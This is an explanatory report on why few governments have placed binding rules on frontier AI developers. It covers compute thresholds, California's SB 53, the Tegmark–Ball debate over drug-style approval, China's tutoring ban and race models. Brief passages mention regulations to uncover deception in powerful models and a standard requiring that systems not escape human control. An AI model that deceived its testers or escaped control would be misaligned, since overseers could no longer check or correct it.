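# Government regulation of frontier AI: why few jurisdictions acted, and whether one serious regulator would change that

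## What frontier AI is and what it means to regulate it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. Regulating frontier AI means setting legal rules for what these developers must test, publish or report and, in the strictest schemes, whether they may release a model at all. Regulating the uses of AI is a separate matter because it places duties on those who use a model, such as a bank that lets one decide on loans.

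By the mid-2020s, few governments had put such duties on developers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) found that as of January 2025, regulatory frameworks for these models were still scarce and many proposed laws had stalled before enactment. A few more laws have passed since, but few governments have binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty.

### How a law identifies a frontier developer

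*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Foundation models learn from very broad data and can serve many purposes. The report's examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3, none of which would make the list at the end of 2026. Because the models that fit this definition change every few months, a company needs a firmer one to know whether a law covers it, ideally before it pays for the training.

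Lawmakers therefore use a stand-in, the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. Duties apply above a set number, called the compute threshold. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating by dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, whereas they plan and buy computation in advance. A high threshold also spares almost everyone, because only a few companies can afford training runs of that size. The most common figure in American proposals is 10^26 operations, roughly five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

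California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets one test for models and another for their developers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an entry in a public database of AI laws). A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The company that trained it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

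For example, a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and earned $600 million last year is over both lines. It must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the model inside the company. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about a sixth of one percent of this company's annual revenue.

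If the same company had earned $400 million, it would still be a frontier developer, but with lighter duties. It would have to publish a short report at release on such things as intended uses and restrictions, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers. If a parent company with $200 million of its own revenue controlled the developer, their revenues would be combined and the full duties would apply. Compute is also added together, so the law covers a developer that uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations on the original training run and another 0.5 × 10^26 on later rounds of training, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

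Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for six models from 2025, along with their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of general ability.

| Model | Developer and country | Training compute (operations) | Capability score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
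| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI, United States | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and have the same score, yet Grok 3 took nearly ninety times the computation. GPT-5, the best model in the table, falls below California's threshold if Epoch AI's figure for it is right, but Epoch AI labels its numbers for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. That would cover GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max but not R1 or Kimi.

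Caputo expected this mismatch to grow. Thresholds date from when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and he argued that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. California's rule covers part of that shift because it counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), but it does not count the computation a model uses while answering. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

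### Who builds frontier models, and where

Most frontier developers are American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok), which Epoch believes are the five developers with the most computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. SpaceXAI had the least of the five, equal to about 0.6 million. Google DeepMind began as a London company and still operates partly in Britain, but Google has owned it since 2014.

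China has the only other large group of developers. Epoch AI's study of hiring at six of the most notable Chinese AI companies covered DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. A longer list would include Tencent and Xiaomi. In mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied the five most-used models, and six of the top ten, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many developers' models (Fortune, 2026). Europe's best-known entrant is Mistral AI of France, whose Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when the leading American models scored about 147.

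Whether the Chinese companies are "at the frontier" depends on how strictly one defines the term. From 2023 through 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. The gap has not narrowed much since. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026 (CAISI 2026). Among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest in cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it six to seven months behind the closed models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses a looser definition and counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle,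 because they compete globally with fewer resources.

American AI firms lead Chinese ones by much more in revenue than in ability. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. By August 2026, the two American companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $105 billion (Epoch AI, 2026), so a $500 million revenue threshold would cover them. It could exempt a small Chinese laboratory but is unlikely to exempt Alibaba's, because the whole group's revenue would count.

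### Degrees of regulation

Governments have a range of instruments, which differ mostly in how much they leave to the developer.

The weakest is a voluntary commitment, which a company can abandon without breaking any law. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and left out some frontier developers.

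A transparency duty turns some of those promises into law. The developer must publish its safety plans or test results, or report incidents, but does not need permission to release a model. California's act is of this type, but it also makes large developers liable to a penalty if they fail to follow their own published plans. Because developers write these plans themselves, they can choose to promise little.

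Under a pure transparency duty, the public mostly has to take the company's word for what it does. Third-party audits address this weakness by having an independent body check compliance. Bommasani and colleagues noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual audits in 2025. California also came close to requiring them. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits, but large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors took part.

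In a pre-release review, the government or its agent examines a model before the public can use it. The review's force depends on what the government can do if it objects to the model. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, companies may volunteer to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the government can learn about the model and warn or persuade the company, but cannot block the release.

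Review is much stronger when the regulator can block a release, an approach Belfield calls release gate regulation. Independent evaluators test the model, and if the results do not demonstrate acceptable safety, the regulator can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training before it authorises release. He also describes a possible earlier gate, where a regulator would have to approve the training run itself, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Some of the companies concerned accept the principle of blocking releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

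That statement was prompted by the strongest measure of all, an order that takes a model off the market after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees, could access two of its models, Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. The order was legally an export control, a power to require a licence before a technology passes to foreign countries or foreign persons, but it had the effect of a withdrawal because Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply.

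These instruments are ranked from weak to strong by what a government can compel, which does not always match how much it learns. A voluntary review in which government experts test an unreleased model for a month may teach a state far more than a compulsory report that the company writes itself.

### What gives a government a hold on a developer

A government can enforce its laws only against companies it can reach, and the simplest way to reach one is through its presence in the country. If a developer has its headquarters, staff or data centres there, the country's courts can fine it, its police can search it and its ministers can order it to stop. The United States has this power over the five largest developers, and China has it over DeepSeek and Moonshot.

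A government without AI developers of its own may still have a market that foreign developers want. The European Union can set conditions for selling there, and a company in San Francisco must then comply or give up its European customers. This leverage depends on how many customers the company would lose. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judge in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain has neither the direct influence over the industry that the United States has nor the market power of the EU, which leaves it with less leverage than its expertise might suggest.

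A government's remaining source of leverage over AI developers is the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies make them or the equipment that produces them. Belfield compares the trade with nuclear technology: each item on the international control list for nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A government that controls such a step could refuse chips to any developer that will not accept oversight, wherever the developer is. The United States is best placed to do this. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and it found that Chinese laboratories' job advertisements still show a dependence on Nvidia chips. Washington already uses this power against China. Just Security's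 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's practice of sending private letters that require US exporters to get a licence before shipping chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. The department's letter to Anthropic probably used the same power, this time over a domestic company's models.

### Federal and state power in the United States

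Since most frontier developers are American, it matters which American government may regulate them. Each state can pass laws on almost anything within its borders. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but its power over commerce between the states is broad enough to cover AI companies. Where federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let stricter state laws stand, known as floor preemption, or set a ceiling that overrides them. A president's order can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that Congress has granted. California's Senate Bill 53 yields wherever federal law preempts it and allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. It also overrides any rules on the subject that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the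 start of 2025. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would have preempted some state AI laws for a time, so state rules may prove temporary.

### The two questions

The tools to regulate frontier AI exist, and at least the United States, China and the European Union have some power over the main developers. Why, then, have so few governments placed binding rules on them? If one government understood the technology and was serious about regulating these companies, would they change how they build and release frontier models, including in countries where that government has no authority?

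## The view that governments have hardly tried

Some people who worry about AI risk think so few governments have binding rules on AI because hardly any have tried to make them. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a main subject, expressed this view in autumn 2025, disagreeing with another participant who had stressed how hard it would be for governments to regulate AI. They were discussing *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The post divided people concerned with AI safety into those who want their own company or country to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, and those who want nobody to race for it.

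The reader's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from California's Senate Bill 53, there have been barely any attempts to regulate AI.
2. Little has happened because of this lack of attempts, and not because the task is especially difficult.
3. Governments may have held off because of an attitude, at least in the United States, where officials tend to assume that the market knows best. (The reader thinks the market usually does.)
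4. A determined government can restrain an industry even when its customers are in an arms race. When China banned for-profit tutoring in 2021, the number of tutoring firms and the sector's revenue fell by about 80%.
5. Therefore all it would take is for some informed government to take AI as seriously as people on LessWrong already do.

Whether governments have "barely" tried depends on what counts as an attempt. If a proposed law counts, the claim is wrong, since Caputo found many proposals that had stalled before enactment, and the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The claim is much closer to the truth if an attempt means a government fully backing binding rules for frontier developers. But that definition excludes bills that stalled for lack of government support, and it makes a politician's reluctance to back a difficult bill indistinguishable from neglect.

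Even where attempts are rare, obstacles may be the reason. Suppose ten legislators want to require audits of frontier developers, but each expects the party leadership to kill the bill. If none of them introduces it for that reason, the record will contain no attempts. The success rate of the bills that are introduced is also an unreliable guide to the strength of the obstacles, because governments prefer to spend effort on laws they think they can pass.

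Some of the neglect does look accidental. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that people worried about AI catastrophe made their first serious effort in politics between 2020 and 2022, with backing from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The participant wrote that the collapse of his business discredited the effort and caused most of the inactivity of the next two years. That explains why one group of advocates stopped pushing, which is only part of why governments did not act.

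Much of the argument depends on the words "informed" and "seriously". If a serious government is one that will accept whatever downsides regulation brings, it is almost true by definition that a serious government would regulate. Testing the claim requires a sign of seriousness that is visible before the outcome, such as money, staff or legal powers.

"Informed" has a similar problem, because the reader seems to assume that officials who understood AI would share LessWrong's alarm. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on technology and helped write its AI Action Plan, is a counterexample. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that the use of AI in bioweapons research is a real threat, but he still thinks that government in a democracy is "meant to be reactive". An administration staffed by people like Ball would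 be well informed and still not do what the reader wants.

Trust in the market explains American policy less well than it did when the reader wrote. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two models, and a newsletter essay, *The Great American Tech "Crackdown" Is Looking Like China's*, compared Washington's behaviour with Beijing's. But this change supports the reader's conclusion, because an attitude that can change within a year is a weak barrier to regulation.

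### China's ban on for-profit tutoring

The main evidence for this view comes from another industry, private tutoring in China. Chinese pupils compete for places at good schools in high-stakes exams, so every family that buys extra lessons puts pressure on others to do the same. The government had tried to reduce that pressure since 1988. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* that studies generally found those earlier measures ineffective, partly because the rules were vague and hard to monitor. By 2021 the tutoring industry was worth about $100 billion.

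In July 2021 the Chinese government tried again with a policy called "Double Reduction", which aimed to cut both homework and tutoring. This time the rules were specific, limiting homework by grade and restricting the days and hours when tutoring firms could operate. Companies that taught the school curriculum could no longer make profits, raise capital or go public, Fortune (2021) reported, and existing firms had to become non-profits or close. The government had also prepared to enforce the rules. A month earlier, the education ministry had set up a department to supervise tutoring firms, according to a summary by the Australian Department of Education, Skills and Employment.

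The industry shrank at once. Shares in TAL, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell 71% in New York on Friday, the day before the rules came out. By late Saturday night, a competitor, Gaotu, had promised to comply. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that within four months, online job postings by tutoring firms fell by 89%, the number of new firms halved and closures tripled. In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), they estimate that the policy reduced job openings by more than three million in those four months. Arts and sports tutoring, which the government had meant to encourage, also contracted, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business.

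The LessWrong reader's figure of 80% is too low for the fall in the number of tutoring firms and uncertain for revenue. *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022), a report in the state-run China Daily, gives the education ministry's count of firms, which fell by about 90%. The revenue figure matches a statement by Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, about his own company. The South China Morning Post reported this as a fall in revenue, but a Reuters story on Euronews (2022) called it operating income and noted that Yu gave no time period. The accounts of New Oriental and TAL also record large falls, but of different sizes.

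| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tutoring firms | 124,000 | 9,728 | −92% |
| Online tutoring firms | 263 | 34 | −87% |
| TAL, annual revenue | $4,391 million (year to February 2022) | $1,020 million (year to February 2023) | −77% |
| New Oriental, quarterly revenue | $1,212 million (to May 2021) | $524 million (to May 2022) | −57% |

TAL's "before" year includes several months under the ban, so its revenue comparison is imperfect. More importantly, none of these figures covers tutoring outside registered companies.

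Liu and colleagues surveyed households online and estimated how strictly each city enforced the policy each year by counting government documents and news articles that contained certain keywords. Stricter enforcement made children more likely to have private tutoring, mainly because families switched from classes to one-to-one lessons. It also increased families' spending on tutoring and the time parents spent helping with schoolwork. The poorest quarter of families did not buy more tutoring, and their children's results got worse. Counting documents is a rough measure of enforcement, but reporters found much the same pattern. Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023) reports that the policy had the opposite of its intended effect on many middle-class families.

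*China's private tutoring firms emerge from the shadows after crackdown*, a Reuters report by Hall and Chen (2024), describes how the trade survived. Firms sold mathematics as "logical thinking". An English school in Zhejiang province laid off 60% of its staff and carried on by teaching science in English. One mother said that tutoring centres had closed the curtains during lessons. Parents who could afford it hired home tutors at up to 800 yuan (about $110) a class. According to the state-run Global Times, the government took about two years to issue penalties for illegal tutoring, including warnings and fines.

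By 2024 enforcement was looser. An executive at a large tutoring company told Hall and Chen that inspections had become much less frequent, and in August 2024 China's cabinet included education services in a plan to boost consumption. The economy was weak and youth unemployment was high. The ban stayed in place, and observers disagreed about what the change meant. The research firm Trivium China (2024) argued that the cabinet's plan supported only subjects such as art and music and that "imperfect enforcement doesn't mean policy reversal". In the quarter to May 2026, New Oriental (2026) reported revenue of $1,529.5 million, about 26% more than in the last full quarter before the ban. That does not mean the banned lessons came back, since the company had moved into new businesses such as selling farm products by livestream.

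### How far the tutoring example applies to AI

The ban worked best against companies that resemble frontier developers. Trivium China attributes the black market to the difficulty and cost of policing small, dispersed tutors, and notes that big public companies such as TAL cannot operate that way. Frontier developers cannot easily hide either, because they need large data centres, many chips and billions of dollars from investors. There are also perhaps a dozen of them worldwide, whereas Chinese officials had to deal with 124,000 tutoring centres. In this respect AI should be easier to regulate than tutoring.

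The comparison is weaker on competition. Chinese families competed with one another, so one government had authority over all the competitors. Frontier developers compete across borders, so a country that restrained its own companies would leave foreign ones free to continue.

Black-market tutoring stayed scarce and expensive because an underground tutor can teach only so many children. An open-weight model, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing, and a copy on a private computer works as well as the original. If one government blocked a model that a foreign company then released openly, people in that country could probably still get it.

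China's political system made the speed possible. The central government could announce the rules on a Saturday without a vote in a competitive legislature, and companies had little prospect of overturning them in court. An American president has much less freedom, and many people can stop a bill in Congress from becoming law. The other examples, China's blocking of Google, its wider crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and its strict Covid lockdowns, come from the same system, so they add little evidence about what a democracy could do.

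The Chinese government also wanted a smaller tutoring industry, whereas most governments want a larger AI industry. Officials still loosened enforcement on tutoring when they needed jobs and growth, and the temptation to do so with AI would be stronger.

Finally, the government shrank the industry to lighten the burden on families and reduce inequality, and if Liu and colleagues are right, it achieved neither. The example suggests that a determined state could quickly close down or restrict its own frontier AI developers. It is much weaker evidence that such a state could make AI safer, especially if the work moved somewhere with less oversight.

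### Would regulation come anyway?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, was similarly optimistic for a different reason. He thought that substantial regulation would come by default, even if people worried about AI catastrophe did not campaign for it. He found it implausible that the public would hardly react to harm from AI, as happens in many stories about AI risk. In one, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and other incidents cause billions of dollars of damage, yet the news fades as fast as news of an oil spill. Barnett argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that AI would improve over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate its failures. He expected rules to become stricter as the systems became more capable.

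He saw early signs in that year's events: President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI safety summit, congressional hearings, an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models, and a statement in which leading scientists and company heads warned of extinction. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, he also wrote that societies have historically tended to overregulate new technologies. His larger worry was bad regulation, and he gave the example of the US copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody infringed a copyright. Some critics blame the act for discouraging research on cryptography.

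Barnett also estimated a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He said several methods would qualify, including testing a model in a simulation, altering its weights and then interrogating it, and using a separate model as a lie detector.

One critic replied that the policies of 2023 came about because people in the AI safety community had worked hard for them, so the lesson was to work harder. A second commenter countered that China had passed rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI even though worries about AI catastrophe had less influence there, and that the EU had drafted its AI Act before such worries were widespread. This commenter accepted that people worried about catastrophe had probably shaped key parts of Biden's order, but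 concluded that governments are very willing to regulate AI without them. Barnett said he drew the same lesson. But a government can regulate deepfakes energetically and still place no duties on frontier developers.

Most of Barnett's signs have since weakened. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no general pause followed the open letter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but none of the chief executives of the American frontier companies signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence when Tegmark invited them to. That was a much stronger demand, so their refusal does not prove that they had stopped worrying. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes governments and companies turning towards faster development, even as polls suggest public support for more regulation.

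The forecast is still open, with eight years to run. California's law lets developers write their own safety plans, and the federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary, so neither forces a company to test for deception. But the federal government did intervene in 2026 as models grew more capable, under an administration that had begun by removing rules. Barnett's theory predicts that kind of change, though most of his early evidence no longer supports it.

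### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark thinks a serious government would set binding standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new medicine off the market until clinical trials and independent experts have shown it to be safe enough. Under his plan, companies could still build powerful AI tools, but could not release superintelligence until it met the agreed standards.

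He and Ball argued over this plan in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast. Ball objected first that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any definition would also cover useful systems, such as one that solved the unsolved problems in mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence and could instead require a company to show independent experts that its system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape human control. The company would have to measure the risks, and the experts would weigh the harms against the benefits.

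To illustrate, he used thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would not help if the next drug damaged the kidneys instead, so regulators ask companies to report all the side effects they find. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. The FDA had not approved it for sale at the time, and most of the roughly ten thousand affected children were born in other countries. The actual history supports his argument better, because a regulator with the power to refuse a drug spared the United States most of the harm.

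Ball's main objection was that he did not see what statements regulators could check about a system that can do almost anything. Aviation regulators check positive statements about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that regulators can set a target and leave the method to the company. A nuclear operator, he said, must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build a reactor.

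Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown because they know how the parts fail, but researchers have no accepted way to calculate the chance that a frontier model will help with a terrorist attack or evade control. Drug trials test a treatment for particular conditions, with outcomes that doctors can measure, whereas a general model has no fixed list of uses. Tegmark could reasonably respond that a company that cannot estimate the risk should not release the model. That would make a safety standard close to a ban until the science matures, which he would accept and Ball would not.

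Ball also expected politics to widen the regulator's job. A new agency might start with catastrophic risks, but professions and companies threatened by AI would press it to block models that eliminate jobs, and would use it against technology that Ball thinks would benefit the public. He preferred to regulate how people use a technology. A health inspector, he said, checks the restaurant that sells a sandwich, not the computers that helped to order the ham. He also relied on lawsuits against reckless companies, but conceded that they cannot deal with the largest risks. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, suing would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the harm uncompensated.

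American drug regulation grew mostly out of disasters. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. It tightened the rules in 1962, after thalidomide. Ball thinks democratic government is meant to work this way. Tegmark wants the standards in place beforehand because he thinks a disaster with superintelligence might leave nobody to pass the law.

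## The view that competition and domestic politics stand in the way

By the summer of 2026, many people who build frontier AI wanted governments to slow its development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for limiting the speed of development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed some kind of oversight. Members of both parties in Congress were drafting bills, but by early December they had not agreed on what a law should contain.

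This suggests that caring more may not be enough for governments to act, because people who do care still run into obstacles. Some of these obstacles are much more substantial than others.

### The race between companies

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, offers the simplest explanation of why companies go faster than they want to. Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, can each either race, improving their models as fast as possible, or hold back to spend more time on safety. The scores below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to present the case for racing before arguing against it. Only the ranking of the scores matters.

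| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. If B holds back, A's payoff from racing is 4 instead of 3, and if B races, it is 2 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

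A government can solve this problem by changing the scores. If it fines a company 1.5 points for racing, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 each company gets when both hold back, so neither wants to break an agreement to do so. But if A expects B to race, A still prefers racing (0.5) to being left behind (0). A fine of more than 2 points makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. Competition therefore explains why companies do not restrain themselves, but it is also a reason for governments to regulate them, and it helps explain why some companies ask for regulation.

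### The race between countries

The same game can describe the United States and China, with the same scores, but there is no government above them to impose a fine. If the United States holds back its own companies and China does not, the United States gets 0 and China gets 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond the borders of a single state. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the same argument in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

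The result assumes that racing alone beats mutual restraint (4 is more than 3) and that racing together beats being left behind (2 is more than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace these assumptions to beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. People who favour racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. If the winner's lead were temporary or modest, the loser could catch up and would have much less reason to panic.

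The scores also leave out the chance that racing leads to a disaster for everyone. Suppose a disaster would lower each country's score by 10 points, and there is a 15% chance of one if either country races. Both countries then lose an expected 1.5 points even if only one races. The table shows the adjusted scores, which remain 3 for each country if both hold back.

| Chance of disaster | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Stable outcome |
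|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | Both race |
| 15%, however many race | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Both race, or both hold back |
| 15% if one races, 40% if both do | 2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Both hold back |

In the middle row, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so a country will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the middle row describes the real situation, because any superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous. In the bottom row, a second racer adds so much danger that a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

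More detailed models reach similar results. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is middling, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The companies care only about profit and have no regulator, so self-interest alone can sometimes produce restraint. But restraint is harder to sustain if a company can keep its progress secret until it releases a model, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

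Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the idea to two countries and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. They add that the country in front may prefer to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

In all these models, the outcome depends on how dangerous the players think racing is. If a disaster means a loss of 10 points, mutual restraint is stable only when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the loss is 100 points, the chance only has to be above 1%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Bessent's remark makes sense only if he thinks the danger is much smaller than that, or that losing to China would be nearly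 as bad. A serious, well-informed official can therefore still decide to race.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry pushes people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can lead to unsafe choices, as well as a taste for risk. However, each participant's risk applied only to them, unlike the risk of a disaster that would also hit the rival.

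The American government has not always put the race with China first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments. A government that believed what Bessent said would be unlikely to have approved the sales unless it thought they would keep China dependent on American technology. China, meanwhile, imposed binding rules on generative AI services in 2023 while trying to catch up. The race is a real obstacle to regulation, but officials also use it to justify decisions they would make for other reasons.

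### Concentrated costs and spread-out benefits

Suppose a rule requiring audits would cost each of five frontier developers $100 million a year, and would make accidents rarer by an amount worth $5 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $1.7 billion a year, more than three times what the companies would lose. But each company would be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would write to a senator over $5. Each citizen would also benefit from the rule even if they left the work of supporting it to others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

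Frontier AI seems to fit Olson's argument well, because there are so few developers. Company heads do ask for oversight, but that is weak evidence against the argument. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. The company heads also want different things. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary reviews, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. Each can sincerely support regulation while opposing the versions the others prefer.

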